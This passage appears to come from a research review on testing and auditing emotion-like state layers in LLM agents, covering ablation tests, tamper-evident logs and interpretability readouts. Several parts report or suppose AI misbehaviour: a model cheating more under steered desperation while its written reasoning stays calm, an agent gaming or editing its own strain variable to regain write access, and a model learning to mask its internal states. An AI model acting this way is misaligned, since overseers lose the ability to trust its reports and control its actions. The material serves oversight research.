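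A module can have faults from more than one class. The dopamine learner, for example, is mathematically wrong and nothing uses its output, so fixing only the math would still leave it with no effect. Chen and colleagues call the classes mutually exclusive, but they work better as a checklist of faults to look for.

The two successful repairs were to the nine-state controller and the planner. The planner could not solve the example in its own documentation, partly because it compared the total cost of a plan with a limit on the number of steps. As shipped, it solved 1 of 36 test tasks. Fixing four defects raised this to 23, and fixing a fifth raised it to 36. Chen and colleagues had predicted that the first four fixes would be enough, and reported that they were wrong.

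The nine-state controller contains a trained network that identifies the current state perfectly in tests, where guessing would be right 11% of the time. It then computes how the state should adjust the output, but discards the result. It passes on the original input plus a small correction based on the state of the first example in each batch, which is the wrong state for most of the other examples. Replacing that state with a random one left the error unchanged to four decimal places.

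When Chen and colleagues connected the discarded signal so that it multiplied the input, the error fell 52%, from 2.61 to 1.26. The best possible version of this correction would have reached 1.24. Adding the signal instead gave a slightly higher error than a broken version did (2.87 against 2.75). The test task required the controller to scale and shift its inputs by amounts that depended on the state. This suits a multiplying gate perfectly, so the result shows that the mechanism can work but gives no reason to think it would help an agent write code or hold a conversation. The figures also come from a single training run.

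### How far to trust the audit

The individual findings are hard to dispute. For example, anyone with the code can give the balance function five inputs and see it return 0.5. But the total of 18 out of 25 describes one repository, which Chen and colleagues chose and don't name, so it can't be used to estimate how common idle modules are elsewhere.

Chen and colleagues also tested one module in a second system, Aura, which claims to have 41. The module measures how strongly a system's parts depend on one another. Aura's live code classified random noise as integrated because a gap in one list made it skip a statistical check. The check gave the right answer when they ran it directly. This is another pipeline defect, so at least one of the classes applies outside the main repository, even though Aura's documentation is otherwise much more careful.

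The verdicts from reading the code are less reliable than the experiments. Language-model agents gave one verdict per module, and nobody measured whether a second set of agents would agree. Experiments covered 11 of the 25 modules, so the verdicts on the other 14, including nine outright failures, are based only on reading the code.

No module passed the 25-module audit, so the static review also never showed that it could recognise a working one. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) describes a more thorough check of a different auditing tool, with 2,940 evaluations across 60 cases and four kinds of fault. That check also included 60 sets of records with no faults, and the tool raised no false alarms on them. The repairs to the 25 modules only partly fill this gap, because Chen and colleagues demonstrated them by running the modules and didn't test whether the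 reviewing agents would have approved them.

Of the 61 criteria the researchers fixed before collecting data, 53 held. They had already read the code, and many of their predictions amounted to saying that disconnected code would do nothing, so the 53 successes are weaker confirmation than they would otherwise be. The researchers make much the same point and claim credit for measuring the effects, not for finding surprising ones.

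### Five tests for any state layer

Tracing a value through the code can prove that nothing uses it, but a value that reaches the policy may still not affect what the agent does. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) measured this with an agent that had to carry out each step of a project exactly once, while the user cancelled some steps and mentioned others again. With only the transcript, a large Qwen3 model completed 38% of episodes without an error. An accurate checklist in the prompt raised this to 55%, an explicit instruction on each turn to 84%, and a gate that also blocked wrong actions to 98%.

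In one episode the model wrote that the checklist marked a step as done, then repeated the step. A checklist module like this would easily pass the audit's third question, since it changes some replies. The gates' stronger connection isn't always better, though. On a benchmark where the agent had to recognise a cue in free text, the checklist did as well as or better than the gates, which enforced wrong judgements.

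A test of a state layer should therefore compare the agent's behaviour when the layer is intact with its behaviour when one thing is changed. The plan below uses the coding agent with the strain variable. "Behaviour" means the outcomes the tester picks in advance, such as task success and the number of repeated failed calls.

| Test | Change to the coding agent | If behaviour stays the same | If behaviour changes |
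|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp | Hold strain at a constant | Changes in strain don't matter on these tasks | Strain matters, though a better constant might do as well |
| Shuffle the history | Use strain values from another run | The link between strain and events doesn't matter | The agent benefits, or suffers, from the right value at the right time |
| Reverse the sign | Make the harness read 1 − strain | The direction of the signal doesn't matter | The direction matters |
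| Best fixed prompt | Replace the layer with a well-tuned instruction | The layer adds nothing that the instruction doesn't | Something in the layer goes beyond the instruction |
| Rename | Replace "dopamine" with a neutral word | The name doesn't matter | The model responds to the word |

One run of each version isn't enough. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) argues that audits that run each task only once miss much of the damage that agents do. If disabling a layer caused a failure in 10% of runs, a single run would miss it nine times out of ten. It takes 22 runs to have a 90% chance of seeing the failure at least once, and many more to measure how often it happens.

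#### Clamping

The choice of constant matters because, in work on the internal activity of language models, setting a value to zero or to its average can put the network in a state it never normally enters. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) mainly avoids this by substituting a value that the same part of the network had on a different input. The equivalent for strain is to clamp it at several values that occur in ordinary runs, such as 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6. If the best of these performs as well as the moving variable, the designer can replace the layer with a constant. Gubernaut's accidental test, with its provocation drive stuck at zero, was this kind of clamp but covered only one value.

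Finding that a clamp has no effect is informative only if the variable would otherwise have moved. *The Pain Axis* (2026) makes this point about removing a "pain" direction from language models that already showed no distress on neutral prompts. Similarly, clamping strain at 0 on easy tasks, where no call fails, would change nothing even if the layer worked perfectly.

The tester also has to confirm that the clamp works. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes an existing script meant to remove the contribution of one attention head, a small unit inside a language model. The script instead removed a mixture of contributions from all the heads. For a state layer, the simplest safeguard is to log the value where the policy or the harness reads it. Each component should also have its own random number generator. Otherwise, switching one off could change the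 others' random choices, as it would with the holographic memory.

#### Shuffling the history

Shuffling keeps the values but breaks their connection with events. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) used a related control on a language model that receives a chess engine's internal state through 32 slots. Scrambling the slots' contents without changing the number of slots removed the model's advantage over a version that received the engine's output as text. The advantage therefore came from the contents of the slots rather than the extra capacity.

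A slow variable needs a less disruptive version of this test. Over the coding agent's first four failures, strain climbs steadily from 0.20 to 0.59. Shuffling those values into the order 0.59, 0.20, 0.49, 0.36 switches the agent into "diagnose" on the first step and out again on the second. If the agent then does badly, the cause could be the needless switching rather than the lost connection between strain and events. Replaying a complete strain record from a different task avoids this problem because strain still changes gradually. The same replay would test for priming in a layer that describes its state in words, such as the Pro-Action Operator.

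#### Reversing the sign

If the harness reads 1 − strain instead of strain, the coding agent starts in "diagnose" mode and gains write access after a series of failures. If the layer normally helps, this inversion should make the agent perform worse. If the agent performs equally well either way, it may benefit from any occasional change of approach.

However, reversing a variable's sign doesn't necessarily reverse the agent's behaviour. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026) varied an agent's emotional state in both directions and found a U-shaped pattern in how often it revised its plan. Swapping a high value for an equally low one could then leave the number of revisions unchanged, even though the variable has a strong effect. Testing several levels on each side would reveal such a pattern. The sign-reversal test is also safer in a sandbox, since it deliberately gives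 the agent more freedom when things are going badly.

#### The best fixed prompt

This is the hardest of the five tests for a layer to pass, and designers often put it off, as Sharma did with Gubernaut, or compare the layer with a weak baseline. *Every 28 Days the AI Dreams of Soft Skin and Burning Stars* (2025) generated prompts from simulated hormone cycles and compared them with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." If a hormone prompt does better, the reason may be its extra detail rather than the cycle.

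A fair baseline is a fixed prompt tuned with as much effort as the layer, on a separate set of tasks. For the coding agent, the prompt should include the rule about stopping to investigate after repeated failures. Everything else has to be the same in both versions, including any gate. If only the full layer can refuse calls, the refusals alone might explain any difference in results.

#### Renaming

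When Mohammadi and Yavari removed the "cortisol" variable from agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, the rate of harmful grid taps in the low-resource game rose from 0.16 to 0.64 on their normalised scale. They conclude that cortisol is a critical deterrent. But removing the variable also removed the sentences about guilt from the prompt, so the effect of the name needs a separate test.

To separate the effect of the information from that of the emotional wording, the harness could replace a sentence about guilt or dopamine with "K is high" and a plain definition, such as "K rises after a harmful action". Without the definition, the model might ignore K only because the prompt doesn't explain what K measures. If the improvement remains, the model can use the information without the emotional word. If it disappears, the improvement depended on the word, and a fixed prompt containing that word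 might work as well. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) includes a similar test among its ten planned ablations, removing the heading that explains what a state represents, but the test wasn't one of the three the project prioritized.

When a layer acts only through numbers, such as the sampling temperature, its name never reaches the model. Renaming the layer should therefore have no effect, and any change would point to a bug. The audited attention module had such a bug. Two subsystems never received its signal because the names in different parts of the code didn't match.

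Names can also mislead the people or programs that inspect the code. *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026) started each of its language-model audits in an empty directory with a neutral name and told the model to work only from the network's weights. The agents in the 25-module audit, however, could see names such as global_workspace and theory_of_mind, which might have made them too generous or too suspicious. Repeating the audit with the modules renamed would show whether the verdicts depend on the names.

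## What can an inspector read from a state layer, and what stays hidden?

A state layer that passes the tests in the previous section affects what the agent does, but an inspector investigating an incident may have only the layer's log. With a good log, the inspector can reconstruct exactly what the layer did. The log is much weaker evidence of how the policy responded or what was happening inside the policy at the time.

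### What a log entry should contain

The entry below shows a fourth failure in a row switching the coding agent into "diagnose" mode. The temperature and version number are made up.

| Field | Example | What an inspector can check |
|---|---|---|
| Input reading | 1 (the call failed), from the tool's exit code | Whether the layer had the right facts |
| Strain before and after | 0.488, 0.590 | Whether the layer followed its update rule |
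| Mode before and after | Normal, "diagnose" | Whether the switch matches the threshold |
| Signal sent | Temperature 0.88, read-only tools | What the layer requested |
| Signal applied | Temperature 0.88, read-only tools | Whether the model's interface and the tools accepted the request |
| Next action | Read the error log | What the policy did under that signal |
| Rule version | 7 | Which formula and thresholds to use |
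| Link | Fingerprint of the previous entry | Whether someone altered or removed earlier entries |

A program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure, is a better source for the reading than the tool's text output, which an attacker may be able to write. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes an earlier study of a simple check on where tool output came from. A single planted line made the check miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged.

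Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness, rather than the model, write a detailed record whenever it moves information, for example when it shortens the transcript or saves something to memory. A model's own account of what it read or why it acted may be wrong. In 240 test runs, half of them with deliberate faults, checking only a log of tool calls caught 16.7% of the faults, while checking the full records caught 98.3% with no false alarms. Without the fields that link each output to its inputs, the share of faults traced to the right step fell from 98.3% to 48.3%. The basic checks typically took less than a tenth of a millisecond per record. Shah and Kathrotia designed both the faults and the records, so 98.3% is probably a best case, but the test is good evidence that a log of actions alone misses a lot.

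How the records are organised also affects what an inspector can find. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested this with 44 records from agents that develop financial trading strategies. A language model acting as auditor found all the evidence it was asked for when the files were ordered by workflow stage and linked, but 43.2% when the same files were unorganised. The researchers could replay all 44 decisions from the organised records and none from the unorganised ones, though a replay counted only if every part of it succeeded.

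### Replaying a log with two faults

An inspector can replay a deterministic controller by feeding the logged readings back into the update rule and comparing the results with the logged states. The coding agent's strain after each call is 0.8 times its previous value, plus 0.2 if the call failed. The last column below shows the result of this rule for each row.

| Entry | Reading | Strain before | Strain after | Mode after | Strain after, recomputed |
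|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.200 | Normal | 0.200 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.360 | Normal | 0.360 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.360 | 0.488 | Normal | 0.288 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.590 | 0.672 | Diagnose | 0.672 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.672 | 0.538 | Diagnose | 0.538 |

Entry 3 records a success, which should have lowered strain to 0.288. The logged value of 0.488 is what a failure would produce, so a person or a bug has probably changed the reading from 1 to 0.

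The other fault is between entries 3 and 4, where strain rises from 0.488 to 0.590 with no logged call to explain it. One failed call would cause exactly this rise, but three failures followed by a success would also give 0.590 to three decimal places. To show how many calls are missing, the log needs more digits or entry numbers that nobody can change. In either case, the agent made the first missing call in normal mode, with write access, so the inspector can look for it in the file system's own records.

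Replay exposes only inconsistencies. Someone who changed entry 3 and then recalculated every later value would produce a log that replays perfectly. Hashes, or fingerprints, make this harder. A hash is a short code computed from an entry's contents, so changing an entry breaks its link with the next one. But an operator who controls the whole store can recalculate the hashes too, and Shah and Kathrotia exclude this case from their security claims. The system they describe can publish hashes on a public ledger, so a dishonest operator would also have to alter copies that other people hold.

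Replaying a language model is harder because it may answer the same prompt differently the second time. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) handles this by storing every model response and reusing it during replay. In strict mode, the software runs all the other steps again and stops at the first event that differs from the log. The paper describes a working system, including a demonstration with 671 events and 103 model calls, but doesn't claim that it makes agents perform better. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that an audit needs the starting state, the evidence, the check that accepted the result and the state that followed, but doesn't need the model to produce the same words again.

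Gubernaut's log meets only part of this standard, because Sharma withholds the gain g and the decay d. An inspector could try to infer d from turns without provocation, when arousal should fall by exactly d. But with GPT-5.5, arousal fell by 0.071 on one apology turn and by 0.080 on the next. The arousal equation alone can't produce both figures unless the appraiser rated the first message as slightly hostile. Sharma says the controller also rescales its three state variables together, which might explain the difference, but gives no formula. An outsider therefore can't confirm that the controller followed its rules.

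### Why a calm variable doesn't mean a safe action

Even a perfect replay covers only the state layer, not the host model. The "signal applied" field is needed because a request can have no effect. For example, GPT-5.5's interface rejected Gubernaut's temperature setting, but a log of requests alone would still show a low temperature on every "inhibit" turn. No field can confirm that a model followed a written instruction, and Sharma describes the host model's compliance as "supported, not proven".

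The input can also be wrong. If Gubernaut's appraiser rates a warmly worded threat as friendly, arousal falls. Replay would still confirm every number, because it checks the arithmetic and not the appraiser's rating.

The variable may also measure something other than harm. Strain tracks failed calls, and harmful calls often succeed. If the coding agent deletes the wrong folder and the command succeeds, the reading is 0 and strain falls.

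A model can also have internal states that the external variables don't track. In the emotion experiments described earlier, steering Claude towards desperation made it cheat more, while its written reasoning sometimes stayed composed. Some servers also save time by keeping a model's intermediate calculations for text it has already read. Shah and Kathrotia describe an audit of seven families of open-weight models in which researchers abandoned a line of work and removed its text from the request, but left these stored calculations in place. The stored calculations changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, and rebuilding them fixed every case. An inspector reading the log would see a strain of zero and a prompt with no trace of the abandoned work.

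### The same reading with very different effects

*Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) shows why the size of an internal reading can mislead an inspector who sees it on a dashboard next to the external variables. In the main experiment, Qwen3.6-27B was given a passage in one language, such as Japanese, and a table that assigned a symbol to each of four languages. It had to answer with the symbol for the passage's language, which required identifying the language without writing its name.

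Mazaheri used a readout that converts the activity at a given layer into a ranking of words. If "Japanese" ranks near the top, the activity represents Japanese in a form the model could put into words. Mazaheri then replaced part of the activity at layer 39 with activity recorded while the model read a passage in another language, such as Finnish. If the model used the inserted information, it should answer with the symbol for Finnish.

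Replacing the output of the attention block, which moves information between words, shifted the readout strongly towards the new language, but the model switched to the predicted answer in only 1 of 80 pairs of passages. Replacing the whole residual stream at the same layer produced the predicted answer in 29 pairs, while patching a single attention head never produced it.

The three patches moved the new language up the readout's ranking by similar amounts, between 1.63 and 1.83 on a logarithmic scale, which is roughly a move from 1,000th place to 20th. Their effects on the scores of the possible answers differed about sevenfold, from 2.56 for the residual stream to 0.44 or less for the other two. An inspector who saw only the readout would have considered the three patches almost equally important.

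The attention output is only one contribution to the residual stream, which helps explain the gap. When Mazaheri removed the direction for the transplanted language from the residual stream, the predicted answers became 19% to 46% less common, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. Mazaheri concludes that the readout is informative but uncalibrated. The comparison of the three patches comes from one model and one kind of task.

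A "desperation" reading of 0.8 on a dashboard therefore has no fixed meaning until someone has measured how the agent behaves at 0.8. A rise from 0.4 to 0.8 doesn't necessarily make cheating twice as likely, and the same rise could matter a great deal in one component and very little in another. Each alarm threshold needs its own behavioural test, repeated for each model.

A dial may also track something simpler than its label suggests. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested whether text about different emotions can be told apart without a language model. Averaging a fixed list of numbers for each word was enough, even after the researchers removed every text that named the emotion. A dial for desperation could therefore be responding to words such as "arrest" and "jobless". This weakens the case for trusting a reading just because it rises on desperate-sounding text, though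 it doesn't undermine the steering experiments, which changed Claude's behaviour.

### An instruction can be present and change little

Many state layers act through the system prompt, the block of instructions that precedes the user's message. Usama and Chang measured how deeply such prompts alter a model's computation in *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026). They ran 17 models of 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on 100 general questions under 20 system prompts. They counted a model layer as altered if the similarity between its activity with and without the prompt fell below 0.95, where 1 means the same structure.

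| Kind of system prompt | Layers altered (average of the 14 smaller models) |
|---|---|
| Persona, such as a Shakespearean actor | 50.3% |
| Output format | 44.5% |
| Subject area | 26.2% |
| Safety | 7.3% |
| Minimal | 4.9% |

The contrast between safety and persona prompts persisted in the largest models. In Llama 3.1 70B, safety prompts altered 9.1% of layers and persona prompts altered 81.5%. But in the 14 smaller models, a simple classifier could identify the kind of prompt from the activity at every layer, with an average accuracy of 97.8%, compared with about 21% for guessing. Information about the safety prompt was therefore present throughout these smaller models, even where the prompt changed little.

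Usama and Chang conclude that models register safety instructions without deeply acting on them, and that this helps explain why users can get around those instructions. Their measurements don't establish this. A model asked for the capital of France should give the same answer whether or not its prompt tells it to refuse dangerous requests, so small changes on 100 general questions may be what a working safety prompt produces.

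They also found that safety prompts and the prompt "You have no restrictions" altered almost the same layers by almost the same amounts. But the measure shows how much a layer changes, not in which direction, so two opposite instructions could produce the same pattern. To test causation, they replaced the activity in the most altered layers and looked at how much of the output resembled code. The results matched their prediction in 16 of 17 models, but the test used ten coding questions per model and provides little evidence about safety.

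If a probe inside the model detects Gubernaut's "inhibit" instruction, an inspector can confirm that the instruction arrived, which the log already showed. The inspector still can't tell from the detection whether the instruction changed the reply.

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, call for common standards for claims about what happens inside networks. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached opposite conclusions about how the same behaviour works, until a third showed that both were partly right but had used methods that couldn't be compared. Their suggested guidelines would suit a dashboard of internal states:

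- Follow any probe with an intervention that tests cause and effect.
- Run the method on a random network or scrambled labels, where it should fail.
- Test it on data that nobody picked by hand, and report the failures.

This position paper argues for standards but doesn't provide evidence that these particular ones work. Lan and colleagues also warn against treating a completed checklist as proof that a claim is correct.

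### Who may change the variables and the rules?

If the agent can edit the file that holds its strain value, it can give itself write access, so the state should be in a store that only the harness can write to. Shah and Kathrotia give another reason to keep it separate. When a harness undoes a failed attempt, it restores earlier versions of the files and the transcript. If strain were stored there, each undo would erase the record of failure, and the agent could repeat the same mistake indefinitely with strain near zero.

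An agent can still influence a protected strain value, because trivial successes, such as listing a folder's contents, also lower it. One fix is to count only calls that bear on the original problem, but identifying those calls takes judgement, so a simple rule isn't enough.

Write access to the log also needs to be restricted. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes a design in which one supervising component decides whether to accept each proposed change to the shared state. It adds exactly one log entry per decision and can't delete any. When it refuses a proposal, the entry includes the rule that the proposal would have broken. For a state layer, recording refusals would show an inspector how often the policy tried something that a gate blocked. This is often the best available sign of what the policy would do without the gate.

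A log should record changes to thresholds as carefully as changes to the state. A strain of 0.59 puts the coding agent in "diagnose" mode if the threshold is 0.5, but if the threshold is 0.6, the agent stays in normal mode and keeps its write access. An inspector who doesn't know which threshold applied can't tell whether the harness made a mistake. Nakajima's system logs each rule change as an event, so its place in the sequence is clear. *Springdrift* (2026) describes an agent that saves its configuration, memory and logs to a version-control system, by default every five minutes. An auditor can study these files without access to the running agent. But if someone raised a threshold and restored it between two saves, the saved configurations would not show the change.

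Before changing a threshold, a designer can replay old logs with the new value to see when the mode would first have differed. The log no longer applies after that, because the agent would have taken other actions and received other results. Nakajima's software can copy a run up to the first difference and continue it live under the new rule.

Sharma's revisions to Gubernaut are a good model for the process. Each one changed a single mechanism, and Sharma set the success criteria before running the test. This shows the procedure is practical, but nobody has measured whether it leads to safer controllers. The advice here on write access and thresholds also rests mostly on argument.

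### When a sensor fails

A broken sensor can produce the same state values as a calm agent. Suppose the coding agent's harness stops receiving tool results while strain is at 0.59, and the code substitutes 0 for each missing reading. Strain falls to 0.47, 0.38, 0.30 and 0.24, and after the fourth missing reading the agent regains write access. Substituting 1 would instead keep it stuck in "diagnose" mode. The harness should record the reading as missing, leave strain unchanged, and allow only cautious modes until the readings return.

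There is evidence that such failures go unnoticed. The Gubernaut test that accidentally ran without valence readings still produced good results. Sending the controller a message that should always trigger "inhibit" before each run would have exposed the fault. In the repository of 25 named modules, Chen and colleagues found code that substitutes random numbers for learned word representations when an optional software package is missing, and a log of the resulting values would look normal.

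### Would rewarding calm teach a model to hide?

Once a dashboard shows strain or desperation, developers may be tempted to reward agents for keeping it low. If the coding agent follows every failed write with two trivial reads that succeed, strain never rises above 0.41 and the agent never enters "diagnose", however many writes fail. Training could produce this habit without anything like an intention to deceive, because it earns more reward. Rewarding low arousal in Gubernaut could teach the policy to flatter the user, since arousal depends on how hostile the user sounds.

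Anthropic's summary of the work by Sofroniew and colleagues argues that training a model not to express emotion could teach it to mask its internal states, and that this habit might spread to other kinds of deception. This is plausible, but no experiment in the study trained a model this way. Such training might instead actually make the model calmer, and a calmer model might cheat less, since steering Claude towards calm reduced cheating.

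Researchers could distinguish these outcomes by training two copies of a model on difficult coding tasks and rewarding only one of them for low desperation readings. They would then give both copies impossible tasks and measure desperation with a new readout built after training. If both copies cheated equally often, and only the old readout showed low desperation in the copy rewarded for it, the reward would have made that readout unreliable without reducing cheating. Until someone runs such a test, it seems wise to keep any reading that inspectors rely on out of the reward.
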